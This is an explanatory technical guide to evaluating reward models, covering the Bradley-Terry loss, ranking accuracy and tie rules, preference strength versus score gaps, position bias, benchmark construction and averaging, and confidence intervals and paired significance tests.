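# How to evaluate reward models: ranking accuracy, preference margins and position effects

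## What a reward model predicts and what ranking accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares a language model's answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers need one because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but nobody has a rule that separates a good letter of condolence from a clumsy one. People can still tell which of two letters they like better, and a reward model learns from thousands of such choices to predict which letter they would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged. The usual measure of success is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer first.

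### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, an answer that a person chose and an answer that the same person rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors supplied human judgments for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36.

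Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how a choice comes about. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the customary substitution p = e^r. The strengths then become scores that can take any value, and the probability depends only on their difference:

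P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the average of −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) over all pairs, where s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The difference s⁺ − s⁻ is the score gap. A gap of 0 implies a 50% chance that people prefer the chosen answer and gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 implies a 95% chance and gives a loss of 0.05. A gap of −3, where the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one, gives a loss of 3.05, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

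The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores this way so that the example answers their contractors wrote averaged 0.

A trained reward model has two main uses. The first is to train a policy, the language model that writes the answers. The reward model scores each answer the policy writes, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score, with weight β, that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because too much optimisation against a reward model exploits its errors. The second use is best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training.

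### What the model reads and what it returns

A pointwise scorer reads the prompt and one answer and returns a number. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both answers together and returns the better one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) draws the same line, and recommends pointwise models where each candidate needs a score of its own. Cost matters too. *RewardAnything* (2025) puts the cost of handling n answers at the order of n for pointwise scoring and n² for pairwise comparison. In best-of-16 that means 16 scores against 120 comparisons, or 240 if every pair runs in both orders. (A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but then one bad verdict can eliminate the best answer.)

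Reward models also differ in the form of their output. The InstructGPT reward model was a language model without its word-predicting output layer, and it returned a single number. A generative reward model keeps that layer and writes its judgment as text, often after writing out its reasoning. Some reward models combine the two approaches. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) pairs a generator that writes the reasoning with a scorer that reads it and outputs numbers.

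Answer order can affect a verdict only when the model reads both answers in the same input, whether or not it writes out its reasoning. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained pairwise and pointwise reasoning judges on the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. Even with reasoning, the pairwise judges sometimes reversed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The pointwise judges could not, because they read each answer separately.

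Labels such as "pointwise" don't reliably show whether a reward model reads each answer separately. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call their DeepSeek-GRM model pointwise because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10. But the model reads all the candidate answers in one input, and the team shuffles them before sampling to avoid position bias. It should therefore be tested like a pairwise judge.

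| What the model reads | What it returns | Can answer order change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A number straight from the output layer | No |
| One answer | Written reasoning, then a score | No, though repeated samples can differ |
| Two answers together | A verdict, with or without reasoning | Yes |
| Several answers together | A score for each | Yes |

### Ranking accuracy

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write out the definition that most papers leave implicit. Over a test set of N pairs,

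accuracy = (number of pairs with s⁺ > s⁻ + ½ × number of pairs with s⁺ = s⁻) / N

A tied pair gets half credit, which is the average result of choosing by coin toss. A model that gives every answer the same score therefore gets 50% rather than 0%.

The rule for counting ties matters little for a model that outputs long decimals, but it can decide the result for one that writes whole-number scores. Whitehouse and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any of their training, as a pointwise judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions. It scored the right answer higher in 42.9% of pairs and tied in 25.1%. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is 42.9%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If ties get half credit, its accuracy is about 55.5%. An accuracy figure for a generative scorer is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator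 states the tie rule.

Sampling several scores per answer reduces ties, because sums or averages take more distinct values than single scores. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from repeated runs partly for this reason. Using token probabilities instead of whole numbers removes most exact ties, but it may not restore fine distinctions. *RRC* (2026) describes a pointwise generative model whose label probabilities were close to certainty, which made answers of similar quality hard to separate.

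Apart from ties, accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap. Four invented pairs are enough to show it.

| Pair | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Score gap | Credit | Gap after multiplying all scores by 10 and adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

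Accuracy is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%, both before and after the change. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change their signs. Any other transformation that keeps the scores in the same order would also leave accuracy unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry loss, however, rises from 0.69 to 2.50, nearly all of it from pair 3, where the rescaled model now gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1 of being preferred. Rescaling doesn't change which answer best-of-N selection picks. But in reinforcement learning with the InstructGPT objective, multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 10, so the policy will drift further from its starting point at the same β. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies.

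A constant added to the rewards cancels only if it is the same for both answers. A bonus given only to the answer that comes first in the input, or to the longer one, remains after the subtraction and can reverse the ranking.

### Two meanings of "margin"

Papers use "margin" for two different quantities. Preference strength is how strongly the human label favours the winner, such as "much better" rather than "slightly better", or nine votes to none rather than five to four. It is a property of the test pair, so it stays the same whichever reward model is tested. The score gap is the difference between the scores a model gives the two responses, so it can differ between models on the same pair. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the gaps that their pairwise and pointwise 8B judges produced on the same benchmark. The pairwise judge, which they had also asked for scores, scored the right and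 wrong answers further apart.

Razin and colleagues use "margin" to mean the score gap. Their "verifier with margin δ" scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the word once for human preference and once for the distance between scores while discussing a single table in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

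A pair of answers can have high preference strength but a small score gap. Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and two answers are identical except that one gives 1989 and the other 1987. Every annotator marks the first as much better. A reward model that responds mainly to tone and structure might score them 3.1 and 3.0, a gap of 0.1, which implies a 52% probability that the first is preferred.

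Now suppose the user asks what to pack for a weekend by the sea. One answer is a sensible paragraph, and the other gives much the same advice under headings, at twice the length. Five of nine annotators prefer the longer answer, and only slightly. A reward model that has learned to favor formatting might score the longer answer 4.0 and the shorter one 1.0. That gap of 3 implies a 95% probability that the longer answer is preferred, although the annotators were almost evenly split. Ranking accuracy counts both this pair and the previous one as fully correct.

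### Why 100% is not the ceiling

A perfect score would require every pair to have a correct answer, and many pairs don't have one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) made this point about its own labelling task, especially for similar outputs.

In InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of labellers agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups and trained the reward model on data from four. The model predicted the preferences of labellers in those groups with 72.4% accuracy, and of labellers in the fifth with 69.6% accuracy.

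Agreement has not risen much since, which is unsurprising because the tasks have become harder. Lv and colleagues had three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports around 80% agreement when annotators rechecked 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers without seeing each other's labels.

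People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had first said "slightly better".

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose a share q of the annotator pool, at least half, prefers answer A on some pair. Two annotators drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random annotator with probability q, which is never lower. At q = 0.8, two annotators agree 68% of the time, while the model matches an annotator 80% of the time, because only one person's noise affects the comparison instead of two people's. An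 agreement rate of 71.4% therefore does not establish an upper bound on accuracy, although Lv and colleagues call it a practical one and conclude that their own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap.

For a test set with agreement rate a, the best possible average accuracy against single human labels lies between a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1). The lower end applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper end applies if every pair divides them in the same proportion. For a = 71.4%, the range is 71.4% to about 83%. The test labels of Lv and colleagues are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than single labels and raise the upper end to about 92%. These calculations treat the annotators as independent draws from one pool. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three labellers raised measured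 agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The agreement rate is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can take. On this arithmetic, the limit for InstructGPT's reward model could be as high as 84%, even though its 72.4% accuracy nearly matches the 72.6% agreement rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise compares its model's 72.8% with the 73.9% repeat rate, but that rate has the further problem of resting on only 46 comparisons. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 84%, even ignoring that all the comparisons come from ten people.

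### Four questions that one accuracy leaves open

If someone reports 72% ranking accuracy for a new reward model, we still need to know which pairs it was tested on, how large its preference margins were, in which order the responses were presented, and what the model will be used for.

The choice of pairs alone can change ranking accuracy substantially. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a decisive human winner. One reached 87.5% on mathematics and 73.9% on coding, while the other reached 70.8% and 57.3%. Changing the mix of subjects could therefore shift either model's average by several points.

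Ranking accuracy doesn't show how confident a reward model is, because it ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. A model that ranks 28% of pairs incorrectly may make those errors on near-ties, where a user could disregard its ranking, or on pairs where its scores implied 95% certainty. Only a calibration check, which compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, can distinguish these cases.

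The order of the two responses may matter more than anything else for a pairwise judge. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark with 67.4% accuracy in one order and 42.3% in the other, so testing only the first order would have made it look like a decent judge.

Ranking fixed pairs well is different from improving a policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that policies trained on a fixed set of pairs classified pairs better than policies trained on their own fresh answers, but wrote worse answers. The classifiers were the policies themselves, not separate reward models, so the result does not directly carry over to reward models. It is still a reason to measure a reward model's effect on the answers people finally receive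 rather than infer it from the 72%.

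## Choosing the test pairs and computing the overall accuracy

An evaluator who builds or picks a test set has to decide how to label the better answer, which models should write the answers, and how many answers the reward model should choose between. How the evaluator averages the results can also change which of two reward models scores higher.

### Where the labels come from

Human votes are the obvious source of test pairs, since a reward model is meant to predict what people prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses them for half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model to train a policy.) The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they like better. The team sampled 50,000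 of these comparisons so that 20 models appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, which left 16,038 pairs. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages.

Votes cover matters of taste that no program can check, and a team can collect new ones as models change. But each label is one visitor's judgment, and the visitor may not have checked whether the answer is true. The most accurate trained reward model in PPE, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which nearly always picks the longer answer, agreed with 59.8%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, did slightly worse, at 59.3%. A useful baseline for accuracy on these votes is therefore about 60%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing.

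The other half of PPE uses verified correctness. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 answers to each question and used the tests' own checking programs to mark each one right or wrong. The resulting set has 2,555 questions. A test pair consists of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. These labels don't depend on anyone's taste, and always picking the longer answer gets only 46% of the pairs right.

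This method can't be used for the many requests that have no checkable answer. It also assumes that an expert would always prefer the correct answer, however badly written. And a program that checks only the final answer marks a lucky guess as correct. Partly for this reason, the team generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the sampled answers were right.

A third method is to introduce an error into an answer on purpose. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. According to Frick and colleagues, the answer pairs include correct programs matched with buggy ones and adversarial pairs from an earlier test, LLMBar. When errors are introduced on purpose, the evaluator knows the label in advance and can choose which kind of error to test.

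Planted errors seem to be easier for reward models to spot than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers to factual questions, some with natural mistakes and others from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes. The final test mixes the two kinds because a test with only natural mistakes would have had fewer prompts. A benchmark made entirely of planted errors probably overstates how well a reward model will catch the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

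Finally, a language model can supply the labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the more than 18,000 pairs in *RMB* this way, using 3,197 real user prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five criteria for each prompt and then rated every answer on a five-point scale. Two answers could form a pair if their ratings differed, but by less than 2.5 points, to avoid easy cases. When three people compared the answers in a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. For *RewardBench*, the team measured 74.8% agreement on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness.

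Wrong labels lower the score of a good reward model. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will score 82%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Errors that the labeller and the reward model share are worse, since they count as correct answers. GPT-4o came first overall in RMB, where a closely related model had supplied the labels, so shared errors may have raised its score. Any such advantage can't have been overwhelming, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on the helpfulness pairs by 83.8% to 81.5%, but the results table alone can't rule it out.

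Labels from a language model can also depend heavily on the prompt. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of four answers was most accurate, and kept only the questions where it picked the answer GPT-4o had marked as accurate. When they later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a reward model on these questions, with more general instructions to pick or rate the best answer, it chose the same answer only 73.3% of the time.

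A team training a general chat assistant should test mainly on human votes, ideally from its own users. Verified answers suit reward models for mathematics and code. Planted errors are most useful for checking whether a reward model detects a particular fault. If a language model supplies the labels, people should check at least a sample of them.

### Where the prompts and answers come from

During training and in best-of-N selection, a reward model compares several answers from the same policy, and these are often similar. The test closest to this use takes its answers from that policy. The correctness half of PPE imitates this by drawing all 32 answers to a prompt from one model. Frick and colleagues repeated the sampling with four models, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o mini, reasoning that a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to detect. Accuracy measured on one policy's answers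 may not hold for another's.

Most other benchmarks mix answers from many models. RewardBench 2 uses 20, and RMB uses 14 that range from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards. This gives a wider range of writing and mistakes, but if stronger models usually write the better answer, a reward model can score well by recognising their style without judging the content. An evaluator can estimate how well this shortcut works by computing the accuracy of a rule that always picks the answer from the model with the higher overall win rate.

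Reward models also tend to favour answers from the family of language models they were built on. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on three families to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers slightly but statistically significantly higher than the other reward models did. A test set with answers from only one family could therefore distort a comparison between reward models built on different families.

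The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 makes a useful compromise: it takes all the answers to a prompt from one model but can use different models for different prompts. It adds a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and uses a program to find one answer that obeys the constraint and three that do not. If the answers came from different models, a well-written answer that broke the constraint might compete with a poor one that followed it, and it would be unclear which should win.

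The choice of prompts also matters, because developers may already have used a public test's questions while building a reward model or the policy it will train. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished queries from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked that none of the benchmark's prompts appeared in 20 widely used evaluations. RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of answers, reuses prompts from RewardBench, so good results on those two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

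### Two answers or one right answer among four

A reward model that guesses between two answers gets 50%. Most of RewardBench 2 puts one right answer next to three wrong ones and gives full credit only if the model scores the right one highest, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 41.9% is therefore well above chance on this test, though it would be below chance on pairs. If the right answer ties for first place with one other, the model gets half a point, and a four-way tie earns a quarter.

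The four-answer format leaves more room between the scores of random guessing and the best models, and it resembles best-of-N selection, but the same reward model will score lower on it than on pairs. Suppose a reward model has a 90% chance of ranking the right answer above any one wrong answer. If its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong answers with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so its accuracy would be about 73% instead of 90%.

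In practice the errors overlap, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. If the model scores that answer far too low, it may rank all three wrong answers above it, but that counts as only one failed prompt. Without assuming independence, 90% pairwise accuracy implies only that the model picks the right answer out of four between 70% and 90% of the time. The figure is 70% if no prompt contains more than one error, and 90% if the errors always come three to a prompt.

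*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports both measures for 24 reward models. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. If errors on different pairs were independent, that would predict about 34% accuracy on four answers. The highest four-answer accuracy was 49.27%, so the errors overlapped a good deal.

Their test also gives no advantage to a reward model that always prefers the longest answer, unlike PPE's human votes. Language models wrote four answers to a prompt in different styles, then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers. Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always picks the longest answer gets exactly 50% of the pairs and 25% of the four-way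 choices right, the same as chance, provided no two answers have the same length.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. One of the reward models they trained scored 88.9% on RewardBench and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. But with independent errors, a model that is right on 88.9% of pairs would rank the correct answer above three wrong ones only 70.3% of the time (0.889³), so the change from two answers to four could account for this model's whole drop. The new pairs are probably harder too, since overlapping errors would normally keep the score above 70.3%, but the 20-point drop doesn't measure how much harder they are.

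The chance level of 25% applies when a model scores all four answers or picks one from the full list. A pairwise judge that guesses at random in three separate comparisons puts the right answer first only 12.5% of the time. This may partly explain a result in RMB, which tests prompted language models through separate comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found that these models lost more accuracy than trained scorers when the test moved from pairs to longer lists. On helpfulness, Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 61.3% to 28.9%, while a Tulu scorer fell from 56.2% to 35.5%. Random noise in the separate verdicts would have this effect even if both models could assess the answers equally well.

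### Pairs on which reward models disagree

When two reward models rank a pair of answers the same way, the pair can't show which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs on which models differ. They took 1,000 prompts, rewritten to be unfamiliar, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they kept the ten answer pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most. This gave 450 pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged.

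The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the RewardBench 2 table that Malik and colleagues published, finished last of ten and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B finished first with 91.6%. It had placed twelfth in that table and last of 29 entries on PPE's human votes, where it scored 56.6%, below the longer-answer baseline.

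The RewardBench 2 leader isn't necessarily wrong about three quarters of ordinary pairs. Each model's figure rests on 90 extreme cases, labelled by a single language model. The selection may also favour models whose rescaled scores are widely spread. If one model has large gaps and the other has small ones, the biggest differences will mostly occur where the first model is very confident, and it may well be right about those pairs. Pairs chosen for disagreement are useful for finding failures to investigate, but accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy on other pairs.

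The table below summarises how the benchmarks differ.

| Source | Size | Label | Writers of the answers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 2,985 prompts | Existing labels checked by hand, and damaged answers | Several earlier datasets | Pairs |
| Frick and colleagues, human half | 16,038 pairs | Visitors' votes | 20 models | Pairs |
| Frick and colleagues, correctness half | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Checking programs | One model per prompt, four in all | Best of up to 32, and five pairs per prompt |
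| Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts | Programs, people, language models and planted errors | 20 models, and some people | One right answer among four, except in one domain |
| Zhou and colleagues | Over 18,000 pairs | GPT-4 Turbo ratings | 14 models | Pairs, and one winner against two or more losers |
| Zhou and Li | 1,097 sets of four answers | Prompts written to suit one answer | Seven models | Pairs, and one right answer among four |
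| Luo and colleagues | 450 pairs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 models | Pairs |

### What to record for each pair

An evaluator who saves only "correct" or "incorrect" for each pair will have to rerun the test to learn anything more. Saving the following fields as well takes almost no extra effort.

| Field | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Preference strength, as a rating or a vote count | Shows whether errors fall on clear cases or near-ties |
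| The order in which the reward model read the answers | Allows a check for position bias |
| The order in which the human annotators read them | Separates the annotators' position bias from the model's |
| Length of both answers | Shows whether the model simply follows length |
| The model that wrote each answer | Reveals favouritism towards one model or family |
| Identity of the original prompt | Keeps related pairs together when computing uncertainty |
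| Domain | Allows different averages |
| Both raw scores, or the full verdict | Gives score gaps, ties and confidence |

It is easy to make mistakes about which rows belong to the same prompt. In PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled questions separately for each of the four answering models, so one question can appear in several rows, which should share an identifier. In RMGAP, the 12 prompts in a set should also be grouped together, because they were all derived from one original prompt and use the same four answers.

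### Averaging across domains

RewardBench 2 has six domains, and its overall score is their unweighted mean. Factuality covers false statements, Precise IF covers precise instruction following, Safety covers when to refuse a request, and Focus covers whether the answer addresses the question. In the Ties domain, several answers are equally right, and the score combines accuracy with a comparison of score gaps. Malik and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, but its table contains models from 2025 and earlier.

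| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise IF | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| **Unweighted mean** | | **84.1** | **79.5** | **78.4** |
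| **Weighted by prompts** | | **88.7** | **80.4** | **84.4** |

Weighting by the number of prompts raises the first model from 84.1 to about 88.7, because its three highest scores are in the three domains with the most prompts. It also reverses the order of the other two models, as Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by a point in the unweighted mean but trails it by four in the weighted one. Because the Ties score is not a plain accuracy, the weighted figures are not strictly the share of prompts a model gets right. Without Ties, the first model scores 84.7 unweighted and 89.2 weighted.

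Neither average is correct for every purpose. The unweighted mean gives 160 instruction-following prompts the same influence as 495 Focus prompts. Weighting by prompt count is also imperfect, because the count mostly reflects how many prompts passed the team's filtering, not how often users ask such questions. It is best to weight each domain by its share of the requests the reward model will score in use. For a tutoring system with half its questions in mathematics and half about facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score about 83 and the table's top model about 81.

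Averages can also hide trade-offs between domains, although these are easy to exaggerate. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness ranks of the top ten models in RMB. They took this as a sign that a reward model can hardly be good at both. But if they picked the ten by overall average, we should expect some negative correlation, because a model that is weak on one gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other. A correlation across all the models tested would be better evidence.

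A similar choice arises within a domain when some prompts have more pairs than others. A plain average over pairs gives those prompts more weight. Computing the accuracy for each prompt and then averaging the results gives all prompts equal weight.

### The standard error and resampling by prompt

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy a on N independent pairs,

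standard error = √(a(1 − a) / N)

and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way. For 72% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 1.42 points, so the interval is 72% plus or minus 2.8 points. To narrow it to one point either way would take about 7,700 pairs.

Domain scores are much less certain. Three models in the RewardBench 2 table, including Claude Opus 4, score 41.9% on the 160 Precise IF prompts. The margin of error is 7.6 points, so the interval runs from about 34% to 50%. The whole interval is above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is too wide to distinguish these models from many others with similar scores.

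The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better. For the 98.4% accuracy on Focus, the simple interval is 97.3% to 99.5% and the Wilson interval is 96.8% to 99.2%. If ties earn half credit, the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty. The exact version divides the standard deviation of the credits by √N.

The standard error of an average across domains is the square root of the sum of each domain's squared standard error times its squared weight. Without the Ties domain, the top model's unweighted mean of 84.7 has a margin of error of about 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for its prompt-weighted mean of 89.2. About 86% of the variance in the unweighted mean comes from Precise IF and Math, the two smallest of the five remaining domains.

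These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same prompt usually aren't, because a reward model that misinterprets the prompt tends to rank several of them incorrectly. If every prompt has m pairs and the correlation between results on the same prompt is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

PPE draws five pairs from each of its 2,555 correctness prompts, or 12,775 in all. For an accuracy of 69%, the simple formula, which treats the pairs as independent, gives a margin of error of 0.8 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same prompt, the margin is 1.2 points. If all five pairs always gave the same result, the test would be only as informative as 2,555 independent pairs, and the margin would be 1.8 points.

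Nobody needs to estimate ρ in practice, because resampling by prompt takes care of it:

1. List the distinct prompts in the test set.
2. Draw the same number of prompts from the list at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Take all the pairs that belong to each drawn prompt, repeating them if the prompt appears more than once.
4. Compute the accuracy on these pairs, with the same tie rule and the same averaging as in the main result.
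5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

When the overall accuracy is a mean across domains, its confidence interval is computed by drawing prompts separately within each domain. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts entered the test, but not for wrong labels or differences between the test prompts and the ones users will write.

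### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Two models may differ in true accuracy even if their confidence intervals overlap. When both take the same test, most of the chance variation in their scores is shared, because their tests contain the same hard pairs. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let b be the number of pairs that only model A ranks correctly and c the number that only model B does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) / N. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, computes

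z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats a value beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant at the 5% level. Suppose A scores 72% and B scores 70% on the same 1,000 pairs. The verdict depends on how often they disagree.

| Only A correct | Only B correct | Difference | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 points | 2.58 | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| 160 | 140 | 2 points | 1.15 | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

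The evidence favours A in the first row, but the same difference in the second row could easily be chance. A reader who sees only "72% and 70%" can't tell these cases apart, so anyone comparing two models should publish b and c or the results for each test pair. The same problem affects the top of the RewardBench 2 table, where the first two models score 84.1 and 82.1.

If b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer than the formula. With several pairs per prompt, or with half credit for ties, resampling by prompt is better. Each resample draws a set of prompts and records the difference between the two models' accuracies on that set. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the result is significant at roughly the 5% level.

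Instead of picking the most extreme disagreements, evaluators can save money by running both models on a random sample of unlabelled pairs and asking people to label only those on which the models disagree. The other pairs contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, whatever their labels. In the first row of the table, 60 labels would give the same estimate of that difference as 1,000, and because the sample is random, the estimate would still apply to ordinary pairs. The 60 labels would not show how accurate either model is on its own.

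A significance test comparing two models does not correct for having picked the best of many. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and, for each combination of base model and training data, reported the one that scored highest. For prompted language models, they tried two ways of asking and reported the better one. Both are reasonable ways to find a good model, but they bias the reported scores upward. If 120 models all had a true accuracy of 72% and made independent errors on 1,000 pairs, the best would on average score about 75.6%. Models that share a test set make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Choosing the model on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this bias.

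## Accuracy by how strongly people preferred the winner

Two reward models can have the same overall accuracy even if one misranks pairs where almost everyone can tell which answer is better and the other errs only on pairs where people hesitate. An evaluator can detect this difference by computing accuracy separately for each level of preference strength, though the result is only as reliable as the strength labels.

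### Where preference strength comes from

The simplest way to find out how strongly people prefer an answer is to ask them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no value for a tie. A 1 means "slightly better" and a 2 means "better". The team kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. The dataset has 40,476 pairs.

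Under these rules, every pair with a final label of 1, 2 or 3 is unanimous among the three labels kept. The labels −1 and 2 are three points apart, so a pair with both is dropped. The only split that can survive is between −1 and 1, and with three annotators its average is a third of a point, which rounds to 0. Checking the final labels against those same annotators therefore gives 100% agreement at every strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this result and warns that it isn't an independent check. The paper also left out one annotator at a time, computed the strength from the others, and tested whether that strength predicted the missing person's choice. It concludes that the strength labels carry real information, but not that the steps between them are equal.

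Annotators also use the grades differently. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators labeled the general, science and coding prompts, and their labels cluster around "better" in either direction, while another company's annotators labeled the multilingual prompts, and their labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer. Either way, a bin of "better" pairs from both groups may contain quite different preferences.

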